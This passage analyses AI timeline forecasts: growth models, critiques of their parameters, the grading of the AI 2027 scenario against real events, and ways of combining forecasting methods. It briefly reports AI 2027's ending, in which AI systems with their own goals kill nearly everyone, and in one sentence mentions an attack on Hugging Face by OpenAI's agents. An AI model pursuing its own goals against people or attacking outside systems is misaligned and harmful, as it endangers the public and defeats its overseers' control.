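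Lifland's central values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β. With these values, each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before, so growth does not run away. The values are uncertain enough that 38% of his simulations still meet the condition for runaway growth. Simulations that miss it can also be quick because compute keeps growing, and the median one takes about five years from AC to superintelligence.

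Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states a similar condition. Once AI has fully automated AI research, progress accelerates only if r, the return on software research, is greater than 1. The return falls as researchers use up the easy improvements, and when many of them work in parallel and duplicate each other's efforts.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth that approaches infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because each trip around the loop takes time, called the generation time. If each new generation of AI takes at least six months and brings ten times the improvement of the last one, growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. For the doublings to become arbitrarily short, the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero.

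The runaway condition has little effect on the date of AC because the model applies it only after AI has automated coding and research. It has a much larger effect on the gap between AC and later milestones such as TED-AI. The date of AC depends more on how much AI speeds up research before then, which is the part of the model that the group changed most in December 2025.

### Why the new model moved the date by three to five years

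The AI Futures Project compared its old and new models by setting every parameter to its median and asking when each predicted a superhuman coder. The old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. If time horizons grew exponentially in the old model, its date was September 2028, and the difference shrinks to just over three years. The group divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

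| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it automates coding | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Experimental compute added as an input to research | 1 year later |

Much of the first change came from diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that permanently doubled research effort also permanently doubled the growth rate of software. In the new model the boost fades, because the company reaches the harder ideas sooner. The difference is easy to calculate if β is 0.3 and software would otherwise have grown threefold a year:

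| Time since research effort doubled | Extra progress without diminishing returns | Extra progress with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48 orders of magnitude | 0.36 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| Eventually | No limit | 1.0 |

The mistake makes little difference in the first year, but after five years the old assumption gives almost three times as much extra progress. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to full automation. About half of the overestimate came from a bug in how the code filled in values between the present and the superhuman coder, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of curve.

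Little of this revision came from new measurements, apart from the 0.6 years due to slower growth in time horizons. The group could have fixed the equations in April 2025 with what it already knew. It also now expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in the future, but did not report that either had already slowed.

Varying a model's parameters across simulations cannot reveal errors in its equations, because every run uses the same ones. The chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date was 50% under that model but only 9% under the new one. The spread of a model's simulations is therefore a minimum estimate of the forecast's uncertainty.

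### titotal's critique and the most sensitive parameter

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal had examined the old model's code in June 2025 and found several other problems. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months, and allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%. The horizon then becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

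titotal also ran the model backwards. Its equation for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the model's own developers had estimated that AI tools had made it only 3–30% faster. A second version of the model appeared to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the write-up misleading.

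The broadest objection was that METR's 11 data points are compatible with almost any forecast. titotal drew six curves, each with some argument behind it, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. On this view, extra parameters make a forecast look rigorous without adding information.

Lifland checked titotal's draft for errors and accepted some of the criticisms. He gave the 10% a range, removed an argument that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion, and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. In his revised version, the superhuman coder arrives about two years later. He still disagreed with titotal about method. The AI Futures Project holds that explicit models, even with guessed inputs, let readers see why forecasters believe what they do and change the parts they reject.

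When a reader asked about the December 2025 model, titotal wanted to see it tested against data before giving an opinion. titotal also noted that METR's plain exponential had held up better than the faster curve in *AI 2027*. METR's later measurements weaken that comparison, because horizons have since doubled every three to four months, about twice as fast as the original exponential implied.

The new model still has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. According to METR, changing it can move AC from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AC requires, and later orders of magnitude take longer because growth slows. When compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, effective compute takes ten months to grow tenfold. If both grow only 1.5-fold a year, as they might in the late 2030s, it takes nearly three years.

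Kwa thinks evidence on uplift already counts against the latest dates. If AI automated at most 20% of research work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation is rising too fast for AC to be as far away as 2049. Lifland replied that he doubted this evidence could narrow the range much, because there was so little of it about uplift or the curve uplift follows.

### METR's eight-parameter model

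Kwa's own model, which METR published in February 2026, does without time horizons. It has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and he built and wrote it up in about 15 hours. Its two main equations are:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

In this model, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them. As before, automating 95% of tasks multiplies the researchers' effective labour by 20, but Kwa gives labour a small exponent, α. When α is 0.2, this makes research only 1.8 times as productive, and most of the growth in research output comes from compute.

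Besides ruling out full automation, he assumes that doing more of one task cannot make up for doing too little of another, and that capability has no inherent tendency to grow faster than exponentially. All three assumptions slow progress. His other inputs are educated guesses. He assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks at that time, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

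The same arithmetic as in the first table roughly reproduces his result. If AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and v takes a middle value, reaching 99% requires about 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At the starting growth rates, this would take 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. The full model gives a later median of 2032 because compute growth slows and ideas get harder to find, which together slow progress more than automation speeds it up.

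The parameter v sets how much automation a given gain in effective compute brings. The simple calculation gives dates from early 2029 to mid-2034 over Kwa's range for v. The exponent β has a similarly large effect. The relative weight of labour and compute affects the date less, because both grow quickly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

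Lifland welcomed the attempt to base forecasts on uplift but called the model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. Lifland's criticism seems right. The simulations vary eight numbers within ranges that Kwa picked, but in all of them automation follows the same S-shaped curve to the end. Kwa also could not test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

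Kwa's model is more convincing as a check on the AI Futures Model. Forecasters who reject ever-faster doublings, full automation and superhuman research taste can still use it to get a date in the early 2030s, but they have to accept Kwa's guesses about what share of the work AI already does and how quickly that share grows.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Both models include feedback from AI to AI research, but neither shows whether it is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. This happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

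- the percentage gain in software efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points gained per unit of growth in software efficiency, measured in natural logarithms

They put the first at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 ECI points. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

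To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Evidence from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show any uplift, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to about 9% a point, well short of 15%. They conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, but is getting stronger.

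Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, so each gain in software leads to another gain 0.56 times as large, and so on. Together with the original gain, these add up to about 2.3 times the original. In principle, a doubling of the pace like the one METR measured at Anthropic could therefore happen without runaway growth.

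The comparison of 9% with 15% depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs still grow threefold, the threshold falls to about 9%. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to 7% and reverse the conclusion. But research inputs may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

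The 9% is also an average over a period in which uplift rose mostly towards the end. In the seven months up to Claude Mythos Preview, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. If ECI rose at its usual rate in that time, by about eight points, uplift grew by almost 16% per point, close to the threshold. Mythos was ahead of the trend, so ECI probably rose by more than eight points, which would make the growth per point smaller. The self-reports are also probably too high, and labour is only one part of research effort. These corrections make it unlikely that the feedback had reached the threshold by the spring of 2026, though they do not show how far below it was.

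In a note on the paper by two of its co-authors, METR (2026) identifies the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. It considers several reasons an acceleration might fade, finds none of the evidence for them overwhelming, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One reason is that AI may improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that use equal compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that step eventually needs almost no compute, overall efficiency no more than doubles. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down until AI could improve the second step too. A forecaster who measured the growth rate during the fast period and extended it would predict AC too early.

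Another reason is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whose research Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved pretraining efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. AI researchers might therefore discover better methods that nobody has enough compute to use. In that case C and S are not separate factors, and a compute shortage delays the date by more than the second row of the first table suggests.

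Revenue growth could make the date earlier, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and these help to produce more capable AI. The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model both leave out this feedback, because the forecaster sets the growth of compute in advance. Both models assume that compute growth slows around 2030. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing several-fold a year, that slowdown could come later, provided that chip factories and power plants can expand fast enough.

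## Measuring reality against a dated scenario

Growth models need values for quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A forecaster who has published a detailed scenario can estimate a date without them, by checking how far through the scenario the world has got. The AI Futures Project does this with *AI 2027*, in four steps:

1. Write a scenario with dates and numbers that people can check later.
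2. Wait.
3. See whether events are following roughly the same course and, if so, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Stretch or shorten the rest of the scenario to match.

If the world takes 12 months to reach the point that the scenario reached in nine, it is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. The remaining events should then take a third longer than they do in the scenario.

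Kokotajlo had already written one such scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, covering 2022 to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a reviewer judged its overall pace accurate, although its predictions were less accurate for later years.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

The scenario begins in mid-2025, when AI agents can order a meal or add up a month's expenses but often make mistakes. Some of its predictions for that period are very specific. *Checking in on AI-2027* cites one, that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's Operator had scored 38% on it, and a typical skilled person scores 70%.

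A fictional American company, OpenBrain, then concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. Its systems make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. It has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which turns out to work.

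The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' most likely year for a superhuman coder, not their shared median. Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030. A critic objected in *Comments on AI 2027* that, by the authors' own beliefs, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed".

The authors therefore had reason to expect a pace below 100%. Lifland's median forecast was that the superhuman coder would arrive about five years after publication, compared with 23 months in the story, which implies an average pace of between 33% and 40%. By that standard, a pace of 65% would mean that AI was moving faster than he expected, unless he thought most of the slowdown would come later.

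The authors also did not expect every detail to come true. Lifland explained on AXRP that a scenario containing only the most likely event at each step would be too uneventful. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month is never the most likely outcome for that month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. The team therefore included details it considered unlikely, such as the particular goals that the AI systems develop. Lifland recalled giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Because one wrong detail is only weak evidence against the forecast, the grading focuses on the overall pace.

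### The grading of February 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked 15 numerical predictions. Their main results were:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
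| 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04x or 0.66x the predicted pace |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising during 2025 | Behind pace |
| Compute | Growing during 2025 | Mostly on pace |

They converted each result into a pace multiplier. The simplest way to calculate one is to compare how long the scenario and the world took to reach the same level:

pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

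OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, it reaches $500 billion in June, two or three months later. It actually took about six months, so the valuation grew at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, depending on which part of June is used for the comparison.

The SWE-bench score had not reached 85% by the deadline, so the calculation has to start from the level it did reach. In the scenario, the best score rose 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but the actual score rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%. If the scenario's score rose steadily, it passed 74.5% after 19% of the period, so actual progress was 0.19 times as fast as the scenario's. Multipliers from such short periods are unreliable. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, so developers had made up more than half of the shortfall in a few months.

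For the time horizon, the pace depends on which curve represents the scenario. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66x the pace predicted by the AI Futures Project's originally published graph, which contained an error. It was growing at 1.04x the pace predicted by a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo think their newer model would have given a figure in between.

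Progress in uplift, or AI's speed-up of software research, is hard to express as a pace because the AI Futures Project later concluded that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. The team wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI. The group now puts uplift at the end of 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. Measured from that original assumption, uplift moved at only about 17% of the predicted pace, though the group believes it rose significantly during 2025.

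A fixed delay describes the lag in uplift better than a slow pace does. If uplift was eight or nine months behind the scenario but rising just as fast, the superhuman coder would arrive that much later, around the end of 2027. Progress at 17% of the scenario's pace would put it in 2036.

Even the results for compute involve some guesswork. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they said companies disclose too little to rule it out.

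### Averaging the results

Lifland and Kokotajlo's main estimate was that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got this by grouping the predictions into categories and then averaging the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Much of the difference comes from compute, which was the subject of seven of the 15 predictions and so has nearly half the weight in the individual average. Most of those seven predictions were close to target. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they are most uncertain about how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI system, and they can track capability directly.

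Their reason is good, since the number of predictions about a subject reflects how easily the authors could quantify it and has little to do with its importance. But weighting the categories equally is also a choice, since nobody has shown that a company's valuation deserves as much weight as its AI's effect on research. The range from 58% to 84% comes entirely from averaging the same results in different ways, and doesn't include the uncertainty in the results themselves.

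Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded *AI 2027*'s descriptions of events and found most of them on pace. The main exception in 2025 was the race between companies. The scenario gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real leader's advantage over other American companies at two months or less. One reader complained that they did not name the leader, which makes the judgement hard to check.

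A scenario's descriptions are weak evidence about the pace of progress when they would fit a slower or faster world equally well. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written set of principles, was already true when they published it. A prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable is only slightly stronger evidence, since it could have stayed true for years.

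### The regrading of August 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast.

The group had also changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It left out the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's fictional Chinese company, for lack of data, and it split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models.

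Not all of the increase from 65% to 75% is evidence that AI sped up, because removing the SWE-bench result, one of the worst in February, would raise the average even if nothing else had changed. Dropping old predictions can still be justified, since the latest level of a quantity already reflects everything that has happened since publication. A score that was behind schedule in 2025 may have caught up since.

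If the two figures were comparable, they would imply that the pace rose from 65% in the first ten months to about 90% in the next six, a larger change than the rise from 65% to 75% suggests. A pace of 65% over ten months covers 6.5 months of the scenario, and an average of 75% over the full 16 months covers 12, so 5.5 of those months fall in the six months between the gradings.

The August grading found two clear misses, one of them about China. In the mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes acquiring compute a priority. The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. It said it was not expert on China but would expect to have heard. It did think the scenario was about right to put Chinese models 6 months behind OpenBrain's. The group's blog estimates the real gap at 7 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while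 a copy of the post on a discussion forum gives 4.

The largest miss was public salience, meaning how much attention ordinary people pay to AI. The survey the team had chosen to track showed no increase. The team suspected they had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter on the forum copy trusted the survey over the team's impression, reasoning that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The commenter pointed out that most of the public had ignored or dismissed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

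One of the group replied that salience perhaps should not count towards the pace, because AI does not improve faster when the public notices it. Leaving salience out would move the forecast earlier. The argument is right, and the critic accepted it, but it would have been more convincing if the group had made it before the prediction failed. Applied consistently, the same rule would also exclude China's reaction, unless the forecaster thinks this reaction would change how fast the leading companies move.

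### From a pace to a date

To rescale the scenario, the forecaster divides the time an event takes in the story by the pace:

new date = publication date + time in the scenario / pace

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after about 35 months (23 / 0.65), and at 75%, after about 31 months.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Months from April 2025 | Superhuman coder |
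|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario | 23 | March 2027 |
| 58% | February, lowest average of categories | 40 | August 2028 |
| 65% | February, headline | 35 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August, Kokotajlo's figure | 31 | November 2027 |
| 84% | February, median of individual predictions | 27 | July 2027 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | 26 | June 2027 |

The choice of average alone moves the February date by more than a year, from August 2028 to July 2027.

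The AI Futures Project's own dates are earlier. It put an Automated Coder (AC) in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace and in early 2028 at 60%. A footnote gives the calculation:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.6

The calculation starts at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, and puts the event at the beginning of January 2027, two months before the superhuman coder appears in the scenario. Counting 21 months instead of 23 makes the projected date about three months earlier at either pace. The footnote gives no reason for using January. That month would make sense if AC, the easier milestone, came before the superhuman coder in the scenario, but a reader who wants a date for the superhuman coder is better off using March.

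The February grading also adjusted for a slowdown that Lifland and Kokotajlo expected in the growth of compute and research staff. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo set up the AI Futures Model to reproduce these dates with no slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They noted that the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, which would shorten the period.

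The August formula has no such adjustment, so its mid-2027 date is comparable to February's unadjusted date of December 2027. The higher pace therefore moved the forecast only about four months earlier. Comparing August's date with February's adjusted date of mid-2028 would make the shift look like a year.

Mid-2027 was also earlier than any of the team's overall forecasts at the time. In the AI Futures Project's August post, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

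### Where the method can mislead

Revenue, valuations and data centres are easy to grade, because companies announce the first two and outsiders can count the third. By the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's revenue was running at $67 billion a year, above the $55 billion that *AI 2027* projected for the leading company in 2026. AI's effect on research matters far more for when AI will take over that research, but it is harder to grade, and the graders had to estimate it from a few surveys and trials.

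Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can still expect very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, because some people expect rapid benchmark gains but doubt that they reflect progress towards AI that can do most human work. Naam's comparison of the scenario with agents' real work, in which the scenario's horizons were more than 100 times too long, supports that doubt. Someone who shares it will learn little about AC from the scenario's good grade on benchmarks.

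Some of the scenario's most important claims have no grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that the scenario's numbers for capability and revenue could be scored, but that nobody yet has a comparable measure of whether a model's goals match its developer's. This gap affects the choice between the two endings more than it affects the date of the superhuman coder.

Rescaling also assumes that every part of the scenario slows by the same factor, but the February results ranged from about 0.17x for uplift to slightly over 1x for revenue. If capability moves at 75% of the scenario's pace while compute stays on schedule, the superhuman coder arrives eight months late. With compute growing fivefold a year, the company would by then have nearly three times as much compute as OpenBrain had at the same stage, and the next steps could go faster than in the scenario. If compute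 growth slows instead, as Lifland and Kokotajlo expected, the later steps take longer than the formula implies.

The most serious problem is that *AI 2027* depends on two causes of progress. Until the end of 2026, people do most of the research with help from AI. During 2027, AI does more and more of the research, and each generation builds the next one faster. The pace measured in the first period is therefore weak evidence about the pace in the second. Someone who expects this feedback to stay weak could have written a scenario that matched *AI 2027* until December 2026 and then predicted steady progress. That scenario would have earned the same grades.

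The scenario's path can steepen sharply. In the April 2025 model run that gave a pace of 1.04x in February, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the best horizon was about three hours in May, it would have to double roughly every six weeks to get there. At one doubling every four months, it would reach about 11 hours. Being on pace early in such a curve is therefore weak evidence of being on pace later. The group's newer model has an even steeper curve, with a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026.

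The AI Futures Project recognised some of these limits. Its tabletop exercise for officials and researchers starts in April 2027 of the scenario. According to the group's *About Us* page, this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because major governments might take extreme measures after it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also guessed in February that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

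The pace of progress so far is most useful for predicting when the superhuman coder will arrive, because most of the work leading up to it resembles work graders have already measured. Forecasting the later steps requires evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and estimates of that have been unstable. In August the AI Futures Project graded this speedup as far behind the scenario, and in November Lifland and colleagues claimed it was five months ahead.

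## Combining the methods into one forecast

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had four methods for forecasting when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive: extrapolating time horizons, extrapolating coding uplift, extrapolating revenue, and comparing *AI 2027* with actual events. To publish one forecast, its members had to decide how much weight to give each method and what to do when the methods gave different dates.

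### Mixtures and averages

A weighted mixture combines the methods' probabilities date by date:

F(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that AC arrives by date t according to method i, and wᵢ is the weight the forecaster puts on that method. The weights add up to 1. Suppose that three methods give these cumulative probabilities:

| AC by the end of | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | 2037 |
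|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift (weight 50%) | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time horizon (weight 30%) | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Revenue (weight 20%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Mixture | 5% | 28% | 60% | 79% | 90% | 98% |

For 2031, the mixture is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 60%. Its median falls in the spring of 2031. Its 10% date is mid-2028 and its 90% date is the end of 2035, a range of about seven and a half years. The same range for each method alone is four years, and the extra width comes from the disagreement between the methods.

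Averaging the dates loses that information. The weighted average of the three medians is October 2031, close to the mixture's median. But averaging the 10% and 90% dates in the same way gives a range of October 2029 to October 2033, which is still only four years. That leaves a 10% chance for everything after October 2033, even though the revenue method, with a fifth of the weight, puts about 90% of its probability there. Averaging makes sense when each method is a slightly noisy measurement of the same date, but a mixture is better when one of the methods may be wrong and the forecaster doesn't know which.

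A mixture also does not get narrower when the methods agree. If all three give the same distribution, the mixture is that distribution, whatever the weights. A forecaster who wants to be more confident because the methods agree has to narrow the distribution separately and give an argument for doing so.

### The August 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project mixed three versions of its model, which anchor the capability required for AC to trends in time horizon, revenue and uplift respectively. For the first two, the forecaster guesses the time horizon or revenue that would correspond to AC. The uplift version derives the required capability from today's uplift and its doubling time.

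Each forecaster chose his own weights, and uplift got the most weight. The AI Futures Project explained that the uplift an AC would bring is clearer than the time horizon or revenue that would go with it, and that uplift minus 1 seems to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. Kokotajlo's weight on uplift was 49.9%, according to a reader who quoted the model's website in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post. Another reader would have trusted revenue least, because much of the industry's revenue in 2026 came from companies trying out AI and from deals in which suppliers financed their own customers, and such revenue can rise without any gain in capability.

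The exact weights hardly affect Kokotajlo's median, since his three anchors gave nearly the same date. The weights have more effect on the chance of a very early or very late arrival.

After adjusting the model's output, the three forecasters published these dates for AC, as the AI Futures Project charted them:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
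| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo used the scenario check only at this last stage, when he moved the model's date for AC one month earlier because progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* pointed to mid-2027. This is probably the clearest published case of a forecaster combining a trend extrapolation with a scenario.

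His numbers imply that he gave the check about a quarter of the weight, though he did not state a figure. His final median of November 2027 means that the model's was about December. The scenario formula gives early August, four months earlier, so averaging the two dates with that weight gives his one-month shift. To include the scenario in the mixture itself, he would have needed a distribution for it. He could have derived one from the range of paces he considered plausible, since 90% of the scenario's pace puts AC in March 2027 and 60% puts it a year later.

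A small shift seems right, because the check reuses much of the same evidence. The predictions that the group graded included time horizons, uplift and revenue. Fast revenue growth makes the revenue anchor's date earlier and also improves the scenario's grade, so a large shift would have counted the same growth twice.

### Whether agreement should add confidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors "independently" led to basically the same answer. He had guessed the parameters without working out in his head what dates they would produce. He took the agreement as some reason to be somewhat more confident, so he made his final distribution slightly narrower than the model's.

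As a rough comparison, the uplift anchor alone gave a 10% chance of AC by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031, according to the website figures that the reader quoted. That is a range of 54 months, while Kokotajlo's final range is 39 months. Some of the difference may come from the other two anchors, whose ranges could have been narrower.

How much confidence agreement justifies depends on whether the methods tend to make the same errors. Suppose that each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of σ = 12 months, and that the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ. The average of three dates then has a standard error of:

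σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If the errors also follow a bell curve, the correlation has these effects:

| Correlation between errors | Chance that all three dates fall within six months of each other | Standard error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 6.9 months |
| 0.5 | 13% | 9.8 months |
| 0.8 | 29% | 11.2 months |

Averaging three rough methods nearly halves the uncertainty if their errors are independent, but hardly reduces it if the errors are highly correlated. Close agreement would be quite a coincidence with independent errors and is about four times as likely with highly correlated ones, so a forecaster who sees unusually close agreement should suspect that the methods share their errors. The methods may also agree because each is more accurate than the forecaster thought, and Kokotajlo's argument depends on this second explanation.

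The three anchors all use the same model, with the same projections of compute, research staff and software progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) names two key uncertainties behind timelines: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks. The anchors are three ways of estimating that relationship, but they all use the same estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress is slower than the model assumes, all three dates are too early.

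The AI Futures Project found an error of this kind while preparing the August update, and fixed it. Its model was built as if AI were not yet speeding up its own development, so the estimate of current growth in effective compute was too low. This made the estimate of how much progress each gain in effective compute produces too high. The projection forward did include AI's help, so it put AC too early. Comparing the anchors would have been a poor way to find the error, because the same model generates all their dates.

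The anchors also rely on overlapping data. Anthropic's staff surveys supply much of the evidence on uplift, and its revenue informs the revenue anchor. The Epoch Capabilities Index links revenue to capability, and Anthropic's version corrects the doubling time of uplift. If benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, as Naam argues, the error could affect both the time horizon and revenue anchors, though the uplift anchor is less exposed.

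The people who chose the parameters are another shared source of error. Kokotajlo had to guess the time horizon, uplift and revenue that would go with AC, and his expectations could affect all three guesses without his calculating anything. Someone who feels that AC is close will tend to find a lower threshold plausible. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in forecasts of benchmark scores, where people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains than people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that its forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

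The differences between the forecasters suggest that personal judgement mattered a lot. Kokotajlo's three methods gave him almost the same date, but Halstead and Lifland used the same methods and got medians 14 and 26 months later than his. Final adjustments account for part of that gap. Still, a better test of whether the methods agree would have different people set the parameters for each one, without seeing one another's choices.

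Kokotajlo's argument has some merit, because the evidence comes partly from different sources that could have conflicted. If AI companies' revenue had stalled while time horizons kept doubling, the revenue anchor would have given a much later date. The agreement makes it less likely that METR's tasks alone had misled the group about how far away AC was. That justifies a little more confidence in the estimate of the capability AC requires, but not in the model's forecast of how quickly AI will reach it.

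In November, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the 1.7x they drew from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's estimate is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, the anchors agreed but shared a model that greatly underestimated how much AI was already helping.

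### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

Even a good mixture covers only the possibilities the forecaster has modelled. The group therefore publishes the model's output alongside an all-things-considered forecast, in which each member corrects for what they think is missing.

Lifland's largest correction is for unknown errors in the model. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he set his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model was wrong. He was right, as the group later found a bug and discovered that the model omitted diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project explains that he made the same kind of correction to the new model in December 2025, moving his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. He repeated the reasoning in August, adding that the new model needed less correction than the old one because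 the group had tested it more thoroughly.

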